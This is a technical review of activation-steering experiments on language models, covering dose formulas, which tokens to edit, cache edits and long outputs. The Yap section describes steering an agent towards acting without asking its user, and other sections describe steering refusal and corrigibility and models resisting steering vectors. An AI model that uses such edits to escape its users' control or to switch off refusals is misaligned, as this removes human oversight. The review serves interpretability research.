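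A developer might extract steering vectors from long transcripts to match the contexts where the vectors will be used. The psychopathy result, which comes from one trait in one model, is a reason to compare these vectors with ones extracted from short prompts before switching. The vectors should have equal norms in the comparison, because a vector with a larger norm makes a larger edit at the same dose and can look better for that reason alone.

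### What counts towards N

N counts examples that fit the behaviour, and not tokens. The paper's derivation also covers mixed contexts, although the persona experiment had none. If k of the N examples go against the behaviour, the evidence becomes

γ · N^(−α) · (N − 2k)

With the illustrative values, a set of 64 examples with 16 contrary ones gives evidence of 4, the same as 16 examples that all fit. A long transcript with mixed behaviour could therefore push the model less than a short, consistent one.

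Neutral text leaves N unchanged, so under the formula it has no effect. In practice, it could dilute attention to the examples, to the edited tokens or to both, which would lower γ or a. If neutral text reduced γ from 1 to 0.75 in the illustrative case, the unsteered probability with 64 examples would fall from 88% to 50%, whereas adding the same length of matching examples would raise it.

Li and colleagues directly compared evidence with neutral text in a simpler setting. They gave models a record of 16 coin tosses and measured the models' probability of heads on the next toss. Their steering vector was the difference between the activations for records with 75% and 25% heads. They added it only once, at the last few tokens of the record, and then continued the context with either 16 new tosses or a passage of the same length about a town library.

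With four edited tokens, the edit in Llama 3.1 8B retained 7% to 12% of its effect after the new tosses, but had about 1.6 times its original effect after the library passage. The team attributes this increase to the passage drawing attention away from the tosses, which left the edited tokens with a larger share of the remaining attention. In Qwen3-8B, the edit retained 16% to 24% of its effect after the tosses and all of it after the passage. In these two models, then, the edit weakened because of the added text's content, not its length.

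The third model, Qwen3.8-27B, gave a different result. Three quarters of its layers replace ordinary attention with a running summary of earlier tokens. It kept 34% to 61% of the effect after the tosses and about 60% after the neutral passage, so in this model the neutral passage by itself partly weakened the effect. But the passage was only 26 tokens long, so the result can't be extrapolated to thousands of tokens of server logs.

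The form of the evidence also affects how much weight models give it. Li and colleagues measured how many new tosses it took to outweigh an old record of 64, shown either in full or as a one-line summary of its counts. An ideal reasoner would need 64 in both cases. Nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters needed 20 to 53 for the full record and 9 to 151 for the summary. When a coding agent replaces its history with a summary, the effective N could therefore go up or down, and a dose that balanced the history might be too strong or too weak for the summary. Writing out the counts before answering largely removed the difference between the full record and the summary in the three models tested that way, which needed 58 to 67 new tosses for either form.

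N is even harder to define for ordinary prose. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B rate the emotions in short stories after every sentence. They note that the amount of evidence varies enormously with the text, so a simple formula for its growth is difficult to apply. Steering towards one emotion also changed the ratings of related ones, with sadness raising anger, whereas the persona formula tracks a single trait. Even among similar examples, some may count for more than others. Less expected sentence structures normally prime a model more strongly, but *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) found that steering vectors reproduced ordinary priming but not this extra effect of surprise. Steering and context may therefore be less interchangeable than the formula implies.

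### Where the dose stops working

Log odds changed linearly with dose only over a limited range. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bigelow and colleagues saw the expected S-shaped response at doses between about −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two traits. At much larger doses, the probability of the matching answer moved towards 50%, even when the context was full of examples.

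A probability of 50% could mean that the steered model answers at random, or that it always gives the same answer, since each answer matches the persona half the time. In either case, the model has stopped responding to the question. The second possibility would fit the mathematics in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), where an extreme steering strength puts all the probability on the tokens the vector favours most.

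This limits how much context steering can offset. In the illustrative example, cancelling 144 examples takes a dose of −6, twice the largest dose at which the real model behaved as predicted. Ordinary performance could suffer at even smaller doses. The persona test can't detect a loss of coherence or skill because it scores only "Yes" against "No". *Why Steering Works* (2026) found that stronger steering consistently increased the push towards a concept but lowered the quality of the output. It attributes this to strong edits moving activations outside the region where the model produces valid text. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found substantial curvature in how models represent numerical estimates. If the representation being steered is also curved, a straight push could work at small doses and miss its target at large ones.

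Some models had no useful range. Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini, and Bigelow and colleagues could not tell whether the model represents these traits non-linearly, hardly represents them, or needs a different extraction method.

Li and colleagues also tested vectors applied at every token, which provides a partial replication. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector shifted the log odds by a constant amount as new tosses arrived, as the formula requires. In Qwen3.8-27B, the shift grew with the number of tosses. In Qwen3-8B, the vector had no effect on the initial prediction but shifted later ones by 1.0 to 2.3, and it made the model far less sensitive to new tosses. The effects of steering and evidence were therefore additive only in Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bigelow and colleagues had mainly used.

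### Inference or copying

The formula describes behaviour, and a model could follow it without doing anything like Bayesian inference. Arditi argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) that copying is enough to explain one well-known case of learning from context, in which the model reads a random walk through a network of words and has to name a valid next step. Induction circuits are groups of attention heads that predict B after A if B followed A earlier. Every step in the walk is a valid link, so copying earlier steps gives correct answers. Ablating the heads substantially reduced performance.

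In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) extended the Bayesian formula to the same task. They mixed walks through two networks, a grid and a ring, and gave the more complex grid a lower prior. In Llama 3.1 8B, the crossover for the grid came later when more of the text came from the ring. They take this as evidence against pure copying, but a copying head would also need a longer context to find the same number of grid steps.

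Their patching experiment is open to a similar objection. They copied the final token's activation from a grid context into a ring context, and in late layers this raised the scores of grid links that the ring context had never contained. But the grid context may have contained those links, so the activation could have carried a prediction the model had already copied. Steering with the average difference between the two networks avoids this problem. It recovered 45% of the preference for the grid, but worked much less well on links missing from the ring context. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inference operate together, which is plausible, but their experiments don't establish how much each contributes.

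Copying the most common answer can't explain the persona results, because "Yes" and "No" are equally common, but attention heads that copy answers from similar earlier questions might explain them. Such copying depends on attention to particular earlier examples. If thousands of unrelated tokens in a longer context dilute that attention, γ will not stay constant, and a model fitted on short, dense prompts will predict the crossover point too early.

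## Experiments that vary which tokens are edited

The Bayesian formula represents the dose as a single number and doesn't specify which tokens receive it. In experiments, applying the same vector to all tokens instead of one can lower the largest dose a model tolerates by more than a factor of ten.

### The same dose at four positions

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* directly compares the four standard positions. The team added a difference-of-means vector for each concept to Gemma 2B or Llama 2 7B Chat at one of these positions. For each position, they looked for the smallest dose that made most outputs incoherent.

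| Edited tokens | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

These are breaking points, so usable doses are somewhat lower. For Gemma, a dose of 10 is a fifth of the limit when only the last prompt token is edited, but more than three times the limit when all tokens are. The strength of an edit therefore can't be judged from its dose without knowing which tokens it applies to.

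Multiplying the dose by the number of edited tokens doesn't give a common scale either. With a hypothetical 20-token prompt and an output at the team's 32-token cap, Gemma's breaking points correspond to total doses of 100 for the prompt tokens, 50 for the last prompt token, 1,600 for the output tokens and 156 for all tokens.

Most of the fragility seems to come from the prompt. Models tolerated edits to output tokens alone up to 50 or 80, but edits to prompt tokens alone only up to 5. Editing both lowered the limit slightly, to 3. The value path explains part of this, since the whole prompt gets far more of a head's attention than one token does. Editing the whole prompt also changes the first token, which many heads use as a sink.

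The tolerance for output edits is harder to explain, because the newest token carries the full vector in its own residual stream. The 32-token cap may make these edits look safer than they are, since a longer text has more opportunity to become incoherent.

### Prompt-only vectors

A developer might limit the damage from editing the whole prompt by editing only a few of its tokens. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained vectors for this purpose. As before, the edit adds a vector multiplied by a dose, but they learned both the direction and the dose from examples. For each concept, they used 72 instructions paired with responses that mention the concept, and trained the vector to make those responses more likely when added only at the chosen tokens. Updating the dose and the direction quickly at the same time can destabilise training, so they set the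 two learning rates in inverse proportion. At run time, the model adds the vector at the first few and last few prompt tokens during prefill, and at no tokens after that.

Each choice of tokens thus gets its own direction and steering strength. The table shows scores on a scale from 0 to 2 for ten concepts per model. The overall score combines the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the number in brackets scores only the presence of the concept. Each number is the best from a search over training settings.

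| Edited tokens | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.65 (0.97) | 0.86 (1.17) | 0.93 (1.27) |
| All prompt tokens | 0.54 (1.12) | 0.71 (1.41) | 0.88 (1.58) |
| First four | 0.59 (0.63) | 0.73 (0.85) | 0.94 (0.97) |
| Last four | 0.69 (0.83) | 0.77 (1.03) | 1.08 (1.24) |
| First two and last two | 0.70 (0.82) | 0.92 (1.14) | 1.16 (1.33) |

Editing the whole prompt made the concept strongest in the generated text but gave the lowest overall score in all three models. Editing two tokens at each end of the prompt gave the highest overall score, and editing four at each end scored slightly lower.

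The difference in utility was much larger. On a set of school maths problems, the three models solved 79%, 93% and 97% without steering. They solved 11%, 9% and 7% with vectors at every token, and 51%, 68% and 78% with vectors only at prompt tokens. A written instruction to mention the concept lowered accuracy less than either, to 61%, 89% and 93%.

The short prompts behind the table averaged 13 to 21 tokens, so four edited tokens made up about a fifth to a third of the prompt. On the maths prompts, which had about 1,000 tokens, the ranking changed in the two smaller models. Gemma 2 2B had an overall steering score of 0.36 with the prompt-only vector and 0.66 with the vector at every token, and Gemma 2 9B scored 0.49 and 0.64. Qwen2.5 32B still did better with the prompt-only vector, at 1.04 against 0.75. Bao and colleagues attribute this to its greater capability, though it also comes from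 a different model family. The maths prompts differed from the short ones in subject as well as length, so dilution of the four edited tokens is only one possible reason for the prompt-only vector's decline in the Gemma models.

Continuous steering, which adds vectors at every token, also best resisted user prompts that told the model to avoid the concept. Reducing its dose to 80% or 50% recovered some utility, but prompt-only steering still gave a better balance of utility and resistance.

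### Editing the cache once

A prompt-only vector changes later tokens through the keys and values it leaves in the KV cache. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, edited the cache directly. They wanted small models to reason step by step, and their method works as follows:

1. Run the model on pairs of prompts. In one prompt of each pair the worked examples show their reasoning, and in the other they give only the answer.
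2. Record the keys and values of the last prompt token in every layer, and average the differences. This gives one key vector and one value vector per layer.
3. Process a new prompt as usual, with a neutral token such as a newline added at the end, so that the entry to edit is in the cache before generation starts.
4. Add the key vectors, times one dose, and the value vectors, times another, to that entry in every layer. Then generate without further edits.

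They argue that the effects of ordinary steering compound. An edit at one layer affects all the layers above it and later tokens, which are then edited too, so an edit that is slightly too strong can make the text incoherent. The model doesn't process a cached entry any further, so they think one can edit it in every layer without this compounding. They present this as intuition and did not measure it.

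The arithmetic of attention supports only part of the argument. A head averages the edits at earlier tokens instead of adding them up, so on the value path, steering every token has no larger effect after ten thousand tokens than after ten. Repeated edits can still compound through changed attention scores, or through the generated text, when one odd sentence makes the next one odder. Edits to the cache can also compound across layers, because attending to an edited entry in one layer changes a new token's query in the next, where it attends to another edited entry.

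Cache steering gave higher accuracy than ordinary steering in 19 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. On science questions, for example, Llama 3.2 3B answered 74.3% correctly without steering, 74.2% with ordinary steering and 79.3% with the cache edit. The advantage disappeared on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems that depends more on long reasoning than the other benchmarks do. There, each method was more accurate with three of the six models. With the cache edit, Llama 3.1 8B wrote an average of 297 tokens instead of 156 across the benchmarks, so a single edit before generation affected the whole answer.

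This comparison can't show that repetition makes ordinary steering worse, because the two methods also used different vectors, edited different parts of the model and covered different numbers of layers. Testing the compounding argument requires applying the same vector to the same layer for varying numbers of tokens.

### Prefix steering

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compared prefix steering with full steering. Both start editing at the last prompt token. Prefix steering stops after k tokens, while full steering continues to the end of the output. With k = 1, prefix steering edits only the last prompt token, and with k = 5 it also edits the first four output tokens.

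Zhu and Zhu first show why editing a single token might have the same effect as adding an instruction. Suppose the last prompt token has a value of 2 and an attention weight of 1, before the softmax divides by the total. A developer adds another prompt token with a value of 6 and a weight of 3. Together the two tokens have a weight of 4 and an average value of (1 · 2 + 3 · 6) / 4 = 5. Editing the original token to have a weight of 4 and a value of 5 therefore has the same effect on the head as adding the second token. Zhu and Zhu prove that such an edit exists whenever some change to the token affects its score without affecting its value. The proof covers one head in one layer, and the match becomes less exact as later tokens' queries differ more from the query used to construct the edit.

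They also work out how much stronger an edit must be if it covers one token instead of many. If the many-token edit has dose λ, the single-token dose that moves the head's output by the same amount through the values is

β = λ · (total attention on all the edited tokens) / (attention on the single token)

If the edited tokens together receive 40% of a head's attention and the last prompt token receives 2%, β is 20 times λ. When the team compared editing 128 tokens with editing one in OLMo 3 7B, the dose given by this formula had the smallest average error of those they tried. But the ratio differs between heads and changes as the output grows and draws attention away from the prompt, so one fixed dose can match full steering only on average. A close match may not be desirable, because it could also reproduce the damage.

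For the behavioural tests, they therefore used 50 tuning examples to pick the layer and dose that gave the most of the target behaviour while keeping at least 80% of the model's normal accuracy. They tested two sizes each of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 on refusal of harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a maths problem. Editing one or five tokens often kept most of the effect of full steering and reduced accuracy less. Going from one token to five usually strengthened the behaviour but lowered accuracy somewhat. In some cases full steering controlled the behaviour best.

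Refusal is an easy case for a one-token edit. In the paper's example, the edited model starts its reply with "Sorry" and then completes the refusal by itself. The maths formats are a harder test because the behaviour appears only in the last line, after the model has reasoned, in an output of up to 4,096 tokens. Editing only a short prefix worked there too. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect was carried that far by the edited activations or by the words the model wrote early on.

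The choice of steering strengths may have put full steering at a disadvantage. For ordinary vector addition, the team tried only four strengths, each ten times the one before. If full steering works best at a strength of 0.3, a search that jumps from 0.1 to 1 would miss it and make the short prefix look better by comparison.

### Fading doses

Instead of stopping abruptly, an edit can fade. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered Gemma 2 models with single features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into a small number of active features. A constant dose often made the models repeat one word, so Xie reduced it at each generation step t:

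αₜ = α · (1 / (1 + ωt))ᵏ

Here α is the starting dose, ω sets the rate of decay and k its steepness. On maths problems, Xie used high starting doses that fell to about 1 within eight or nine steps. For example, a starting dose of 600 with ω = 1 and k = 3 gives doses of 600, 75, 22, 9 and 5 in the first five steps, and 1.2 in the eighth. The first step accounts for 83% of the total dose, so this schedule is nearly a one-token edit.

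Other fading schedules are close to constant steering. Zhu and Zhu tested an exponential decay that still has 37% of its strength after 128 tokens. Its first step contributes less than 1% of the total steering. They also tried a linear decay and two methods that adjust the steering strength to the text. One steers more when a trial edit would change the next word a lot, and the other steers more when a classifier finds little of the concept in the current activation. Several schedules produced more of the target behaviour than steering only a short prefix, but none was consistently better on both behaviour and accuracy.

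Some tasks may need steady steering. Xie kept the steering strength constant when making Gemma write only in lower case, a rule that applies to every word. The model never complied without steering or an instruction. It complied in 91% to 92% of cases with either of two single features, 95.6% with a difference-of-means vector, and 80% with a written instruction. Xie did not report results with a fading strength for this task, so a few lower-case words at the start might have been enough for the model to continue in lower case.

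### Delaying a single edit

A fading schedule is based on the assumption that early edits matter most. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, tested this by making one edit and varying when it happened. When they told Llama 3.1 8B to answer GSM8K problems without explanation, it got 24.5% right. When they also raised the activation of a single feature linked to reasoning, at the first generation step only, the model wrote out its reasoning, using 83 tokens on average instead of 17, and got 73.3% right. It got 79.3% right with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

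This edit changed the first generated word from a number to "Let". The model predicts that word from the activation of the last prompt token, so the edit must have acted on that activation. The first generation step, as He and colleagues call it, is therefore the same position as a one-token prefix.

Delaying the edit past the first step removed most of its effect, and with further delay accuracy soon approached the unsteered level. Raising ten features instead of one made the decline more gradual. The task explains much of this decline, because a model that answers directly often finishes within a few tokens, and once it has written an answer such as "16", there is no reasoning left for the edit to change. An agent that generates several hundred tokens of reasoning before choosing an action might respond to a much later edit.

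Steering at a good position doesn't make up for a poor vector. At the same first step, an ordinary difference-of-means vector raised Llama's accuracy to 68.4%, but it raised Gemma 3 4B's only from 8.4% to 16.2% and did not change Qwen3 4B's. Raising selected features instead brought Gemma to 74.0% and Qwen to 60.0%.

### Prefill against decode in Qwen 3.5

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, compared steering at different token positions in an agent running on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. The main vector was for autonomy, meaning a tendency to act without asking the user. To make it, Yap trained a linear classifier on sparse autoencoder features to separate prompts that call for autonomy from prompts that discourage it, then converted the classifier's weights back into a direction in the residual stream.

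The agent worked through 50 scenarios in coding, research, communication and data analysis. It could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. The tools returned stored responses, and each scenario lasted at most five turns. Yap counted every tool call as proactive except questions to the user. The effect size d is the difference in the average number of proactive calls between the steered and unsteered models, divided by the standard deviation.

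| Steered tokens | Dose | Proactive calls per scenario | d | Questions per scenario | Scenarios with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.30 | – | 1.04 | 38% |
| All | 1 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 1.46 | 22% |
| Prefill only | 1 | 1.04 | 0.47 | 1.52 | 22% |
| Decode only | 1 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 38% |
| All | 2 | 2.10 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 30% |
| Prefill only | 2 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 42% |
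| Decode only | 2 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 38% |
| All | 3 | 1.92 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 36% |
| Prefill only | 3 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 72% |

At a dose of 5, both steering all tokens and steering only in prefill stopped the model from calling tools at all.

Yap concludes that the model decides during prefill whether to ask or act, and that steering in decode comes too late. The results are consistent with this but don't establish it. With 50 scenarios per condition, the 95% interval around a d of 0.02 runs from about −0.4 to 0.4, so decode-only steering could have a modest effect. If steering in decode did nothing, steering all tokens should give the same result as steering only in prefill. Compared with prefill-only steering, steering all tokens gave almost twice as many proactive calls at a dose of 2, and left half as many scenarios without a tool call at a dose of 3. Steering in decode may therefore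 help when the prompt is steered too, though the difference at a dose of 2 could be due to chance.

A more serious problem is that Yap tried decode-only steering only at doses of 1 and 2, and only for autonomy. Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B tolerated doses 10 to 16 times as large on output tokens as on all prompt tokens. In Qwen 3.5, decode-only steering at a dose of 2 left the share of scenarios without a tool call at 38%, the same as without steering, so there was no sign that the model was near its limit. The prompt, which describes five tools, is also probably longer than the replies, in which case prefill steering edits more tokens at the same dose.

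Decode-only steering also misses the first token of the reply, because the model predicts it from the last prompt token, which is processed during prefill. In Qwen3-8B, Gong and colleagues could switch a tool call on or off by intervening at that last prompt token. If Qwen 3.5 works similarly, decode-only steering starts just after the choice it is meant to influence.

The ranking of positions was not consistent for the other vectors. For deference, prefill-only steering had a d of 0.80 and steering all tokens had a d of 0.76, a difference far too small to interpret. For eagerness to use tools, steering all tokens had the larger d at a dose of 2 (0.63 against 0.19), but prefill-only steering had the larger d at a dose of 3 (0.56 against 0.39). At that dose, the model still made more proactive calls per scenario with all tokens steered (4.00 against 1.24). Steering all tokens had the smaller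 d because the number of calls varied so much between scenarios.

### Recurrent layers

Qwen 3.5 is a hybrid model. Its 40 layers form ten blocks, each with three recurrent layers of a type called Gated DeltaNet and one ordinary attention layer. A recurrent layer keeps no list of keys and values. It has one matrix S of fixed size, which it updates at every token:

Sₜ = gₜ · Sₜ₋₁ (I − bₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + bₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

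outputₜ = Sₜ qₜ

Here q, k and v are the token's query, key and value, and I is the identity matrix. The gate g, between 0 and 1, makes old content fade. The term with k kᵀ removes what the matrix has stored under the new token's key, and the last term writes the new value there, with strength b.

Yap added the autonomy vector at layer 22, and 12 of the 17 layers above it are recurrent. During prefill, the edited tokens change the matrices in those recurrent layers, so the first output token is computed from matrices that already contain the edits from the whole prompt. These layers don't use softmax, so the weights on earlier tokens don't have to add up to 1, and edits at many prompt tokens can accumulate instead of being averaged as in ordinary attention. This could make prefill edits unusually strong in a hybrid model.

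It is also a reason not to expect the same gap in an attention-only model. But Yap tested no such model and did not manipulate the recurrent matrices separately, so the cause is still unknown. A KV cache also preserves prefill edits, so an attention-only model might show some of the same pattern. In Li and colleagues' coin-toss experiment, the hybrid Qwen3.8-27B also differed from the two attention-only models.

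Steering after the prompt works in attention models. Panickssery and colleagues changed Llama 2 13B's answers by adding a corrigibility vector only after the user's prompt. Edits to output tokens can also change the text of smaller models, as the breaking points of 50 and 80 show, though incoherence is weak evidence of control. It is therefore wrong to claim that edits during decoding generally have no effect. At most, this vector has no effect on Qwen 3.5 at the strengths tested.

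Not every language model separates prefill from decode. A masked diffusion model starts with blank positions and fills them in over several passes, not necessarily from left to right. Each position can attend to those on both sides, and in the basic design the model recomputes every activation in each pass. The effect of editing a prompt token's activations in the first pass is therefore lost by the second, unless the edit is repeated or has already changed a word. Generation also doesn't start from the last prompt token. A steering schedule for such a model has to specify the passes as well as the positions.

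### What the comparisons held equal

A fair comparison of positions could use the same dose per token, the same total dose or the same loss of utility. Which position works best can depend on this choice, and the studies differed in which one they used.

| Study | Positions compared | How the doses were set | Same total dose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* | Four standard choices | Separate breaking point for each | No |
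| Bao and colleagues | All tokens, whole prompt, parts of the prompt | Trained separately for each | No |
| Belitsky and colleagues | One cache entry, repeated steering | Separate for each method | No |
| Zhu and Zhu | One, five or all tokens from the last prompt token on | Tuned for each, with a floor on accuracy | No |
| He and colleagues | One edit at different steps | Same dose | Yes |
| Yap | All, prefill, decode | Same dose | No |

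Only the delay experiment kept the total dose equal, because it made a single edit of the same strength each time. It provides the cleanest evidence that timing matters, but for a task whose outcome depends on the first few words. Matching totals is not the ideal standard in general, because under Zhu and Zhu's formula the effect on a head depends on each token's dose times the attention on that token, and two edits with equal totals can differ widely in these products.

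Across studies with different methods, editing the last prompt token, or a few tokens near it, was often enough to change a whole answer, and it usually reduced accuracy less than editing every token. Both findings come from models with ordinary attention, mostly with prompts well below 1,000 tokens. How long an edit has to last depends on the task. A brief edit can be enough to change refusals or the decision to reason, but rules that apply to every word may need an edit that lasts through the whole answer. Whether steering only during prefill works better than steering all tokens depends on the steering strength, even for the same model and vector.

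Only one result so far shows decode-only steering failing in Qwen 3.5. A follow-up could repeat Yap's scenarios in a hybrid model and an attention model, testing the full range of doses at each position and comparing positions at equal utility. This would show whether the failure came from the architecture, the late start or too small a dose.

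## Experiments that follow the effect through long outputs

Most of the edits discussed so far acted on short answers. When a model writes hundreds or thousands of tokens with a steering vector applied, the effect could fade, hold steady or build up, and the first few sentences wouldn't show which.

In a long output, steering can influence the next token in three ways: through the vector added to the newest token's residual stream, through the cached keys and values of earlier edited tokens, and through the text the model has written under steering. The Bayesian formula predicts that this text strengthens the effect, since each steered answer adds another example of the behaviour to the context.

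Two kinds of rerun help to separate the effect of the edited activations from the effect of the generated words. Running the same text with and without the edit keeps the words fixed, so any difference comes from the edited activations. Giving an unsteered model text that was generated with steering leaves only the effect of the words.

### Steering at every paragraph break

Reasoning models often check their work in paragraphs that begin with "Wait" or "Hmm". Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, steered Qwen3-1.7B away from such doubts. The vector came from a pair of models, one that describes an activation in words and one that rebuilds the activation from the description. At points where Qwen was about to doubt itself, Vitenko replaced the predicted doubt in the description with a prediction that the solution would continue. The vector v is the average difference between the activations rebuilt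 from the two descriptions, scaled to length 1. The edit is

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · v

where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation. At α = 1, the added vector is as long as the activation itself. Because the push scales with the activation, its relative size stays the same even if residual streams grow or shrink along the answer.

To see whether the effect lasts, Vitenko made this edit with α = 1 at every paragraph break in the answers to 120 maths problems, about 36 breaks per answer. The table shows the share of paragraphs whose first sentence contained a word of doubt. For the control, Vitenko added a random vector of the same norm at the same breaks.

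| Paragraph | No steering | Steering vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 11–15 | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
| 16–20 | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 21–30 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The steering vector removed 99% to 100% of detected doubt at every position, while the random vector changed little. Paragraph length stayed about the same and repetition fell over the course of the steered answers, so the text showed no sign of breaking down.

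Rates this close to zero could hide a strengthening of the effect, but not a large weakening. In paragraphs 6 to 10, the vector lowered the log odds of doubt by about 5.2. If half of that shift had disappeared by the last group, about 6% of the paragraphs in that group would have shown doubt. However, paragraph breaks made up 3% to 5% of tokens, so the 50th came only about 1,000 to 1,700 tokens into the answer. The count also covers only English words, so it would miss doubts expressed in Chinese. On competition problems, the model steered with α = 1 switched into Chinese in 37% of answers. Accuracy on those problems fell by 7.0 percentage points, possibly because some of the suppressed checks were useful.

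In a separate test, starting to steer later made little difference. Vitenko delayed the first edit until the model had written 0, 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens, and steering shortened the answers by 49%, 52%, 47% and 44%, respectively. He and colleagues had previously found that delaying a single edit removed most of its effect, but they were steering a decision that the model makes once, at the start, whereas doubt can recur at every paragraph.

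Subtracting the vector was much less stable. With α = 0.25, it raised the number of doubt paragraphs from 28.7 to 53.2 per answer. With α = 1, answers became more than three times as long, and 55% of them reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, compared with 0.75% without steering. A feedback loop probably contributed, because each added doubt creates another paragraph break and each break receives another edit. The number of edits therefore grows when steering increases doubt and shrinks when steering reduces it.

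### What remains after an edit

To measure the contribution of the cache, Vitenko ran the same text of 789 steered answers to hard questions, 1.93 million tokens in all, through the model twice, once with the vector at the paragraph breaks and once without it. The vector changed the probability of the token right after a steered break by a median factor of 793. It could affect all other tokens only through the cache. The median ratio of their probabilities with and without the vector was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2.

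The vector therefore acts almost entirely at the breaks, and its effect persists because each new break gets a new edit. The ratios may somewhat understate the role of the cache, because many tokens in a worked solution are nearly certain in either run, and a token with a probability of 0.99 can become at most about 1% more likely. The 0.9% of tokens outside the range come to about 22 per answer, and some of those could be choices that matter. Vitenko suggests that the effects of the edits don't accumulate because the edits touch so few tokens, but did not test this by varying how often the edits occur.

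In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) looked at a single step after an edit. The steering vectors pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards one type of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. Morise fed the model prepared text token by token and added a vector to the newest token at one middle layer, for one step only. Morise then used a sparse autoencoder to measure how closely the model's active features matched those of the target type.

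The edit clearly affected higher layers in the same step. One step later, the reading at the edited layer was much the same as during the edit. Each reading averaged four tokens, and the later one still included the edited token. Morise attributes the similarity to this overlap and concludes that little of the effect carried over to the new token, so steering has to continue for its effect to last.

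This evidence is weaker than it seems. An edit to a layer's output reaches later tokens only through attention heads in higher layers. The next token was fixed in advance, so if Morise edited the activation at the point where the autoencoder reads it, the next token's activation there could not have changed. Any effect on the next token would appear in higher layers, but Morise reports the next step only for the edited layer.

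In a second version, the model continued from the token it had chosen under the edit instead of the prepared one, and the next reading hardly changed. This tests the text route for only one token, and most single tokens don't commit the model to an answer the way the first word of a refusal does.

### Traces in the text

Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, traced the text route over several hundred tokens. They wanted to mark a model's output so they could tell which copy had written it. They gave each copy its own random vector, with 99.7% of the entries set to zero, and added it at every generated token. They then gave the finished text to an unsteered copy and trained a small classifier to identify the vector from that copy's activation at each token.

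The classifier did hardly better than chance at the earliest tokens, but its accuracy was much higher later in the text. The tests used texts of up to 512 tokens and gave the classifier 2 to 20 vectors to choose from. A simpler measure showed the same trend in Llama 3.1 8B. As the unsteered copy read further, its activations became more similar to the vector that had steered the writing. Their similarity to a vector that had not been used stayed around zero or below.

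The copy processed the text with no vector active, so steered text alone can move a model's activations in the steered direction. If steering stays on, this shift presumably adds to the vector's effect, so the total effect could build up.

However, the rise with position doesn't show that steering gets stronger, because a later token's activation draws on all the text before it. Even if every token carried the same faint trace of the vector, the vector would be easier to identify at token 400 than at token 4. Classifying equal-length passages from the start and end of the steered texts, each without the rest of its text, would separate the two explanations. The experiment also used random vectors, which have no target behaviour, so it can't show a behaviour becoming more frequent.

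### When the model interrupts itself

Steered text already in the context can also counteract the steering vector. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 practical questions while steering every generated token towards an unrelated topic. They set the steering strength for each topic so that the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability and steered it towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, stopped, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then explained probability, with a stray reference to optics.

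A judge model counted a new attempt only where the text explicitly started over. Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and in 3.8% of all steered responses it did so and its last attempt scored higher than its first. The four smaller models all stayed below 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. A different kind of vector, made from Wikipedia articles, gave a similar result, 3.6% instead of 3.8%.

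Successful restarts were most common slightly below the calibrated dose. At those doses, the model drifted off topic but could still write coherently, while higher doses led to repetition. A written instruction to stop and get back on track raised the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%.

To look for a mechanism, the team paired answers with the right or the wrong question and searched for features that responded differently to the two. They found 26 and set them to zero during steering:

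| Llama-3.3-70B under steering | Responses with a restart | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No features removed | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |

Removing the selected features cut restarts by 25%. The random features were active as often and as strongly, so the drop is not a general effect of removing active features. First attempts scored about the same in all three conditions. On 20 new questions, restarts fell from 9.6% to 5.9%, but that was a drop from only about 23 responses to 14. Roughly half of the 26 features were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text, and most restarts still happened with all 26 removed. The features are evidently part of the mechanism, but they don't seem to be dedicated to detecting when the model goes off topic.

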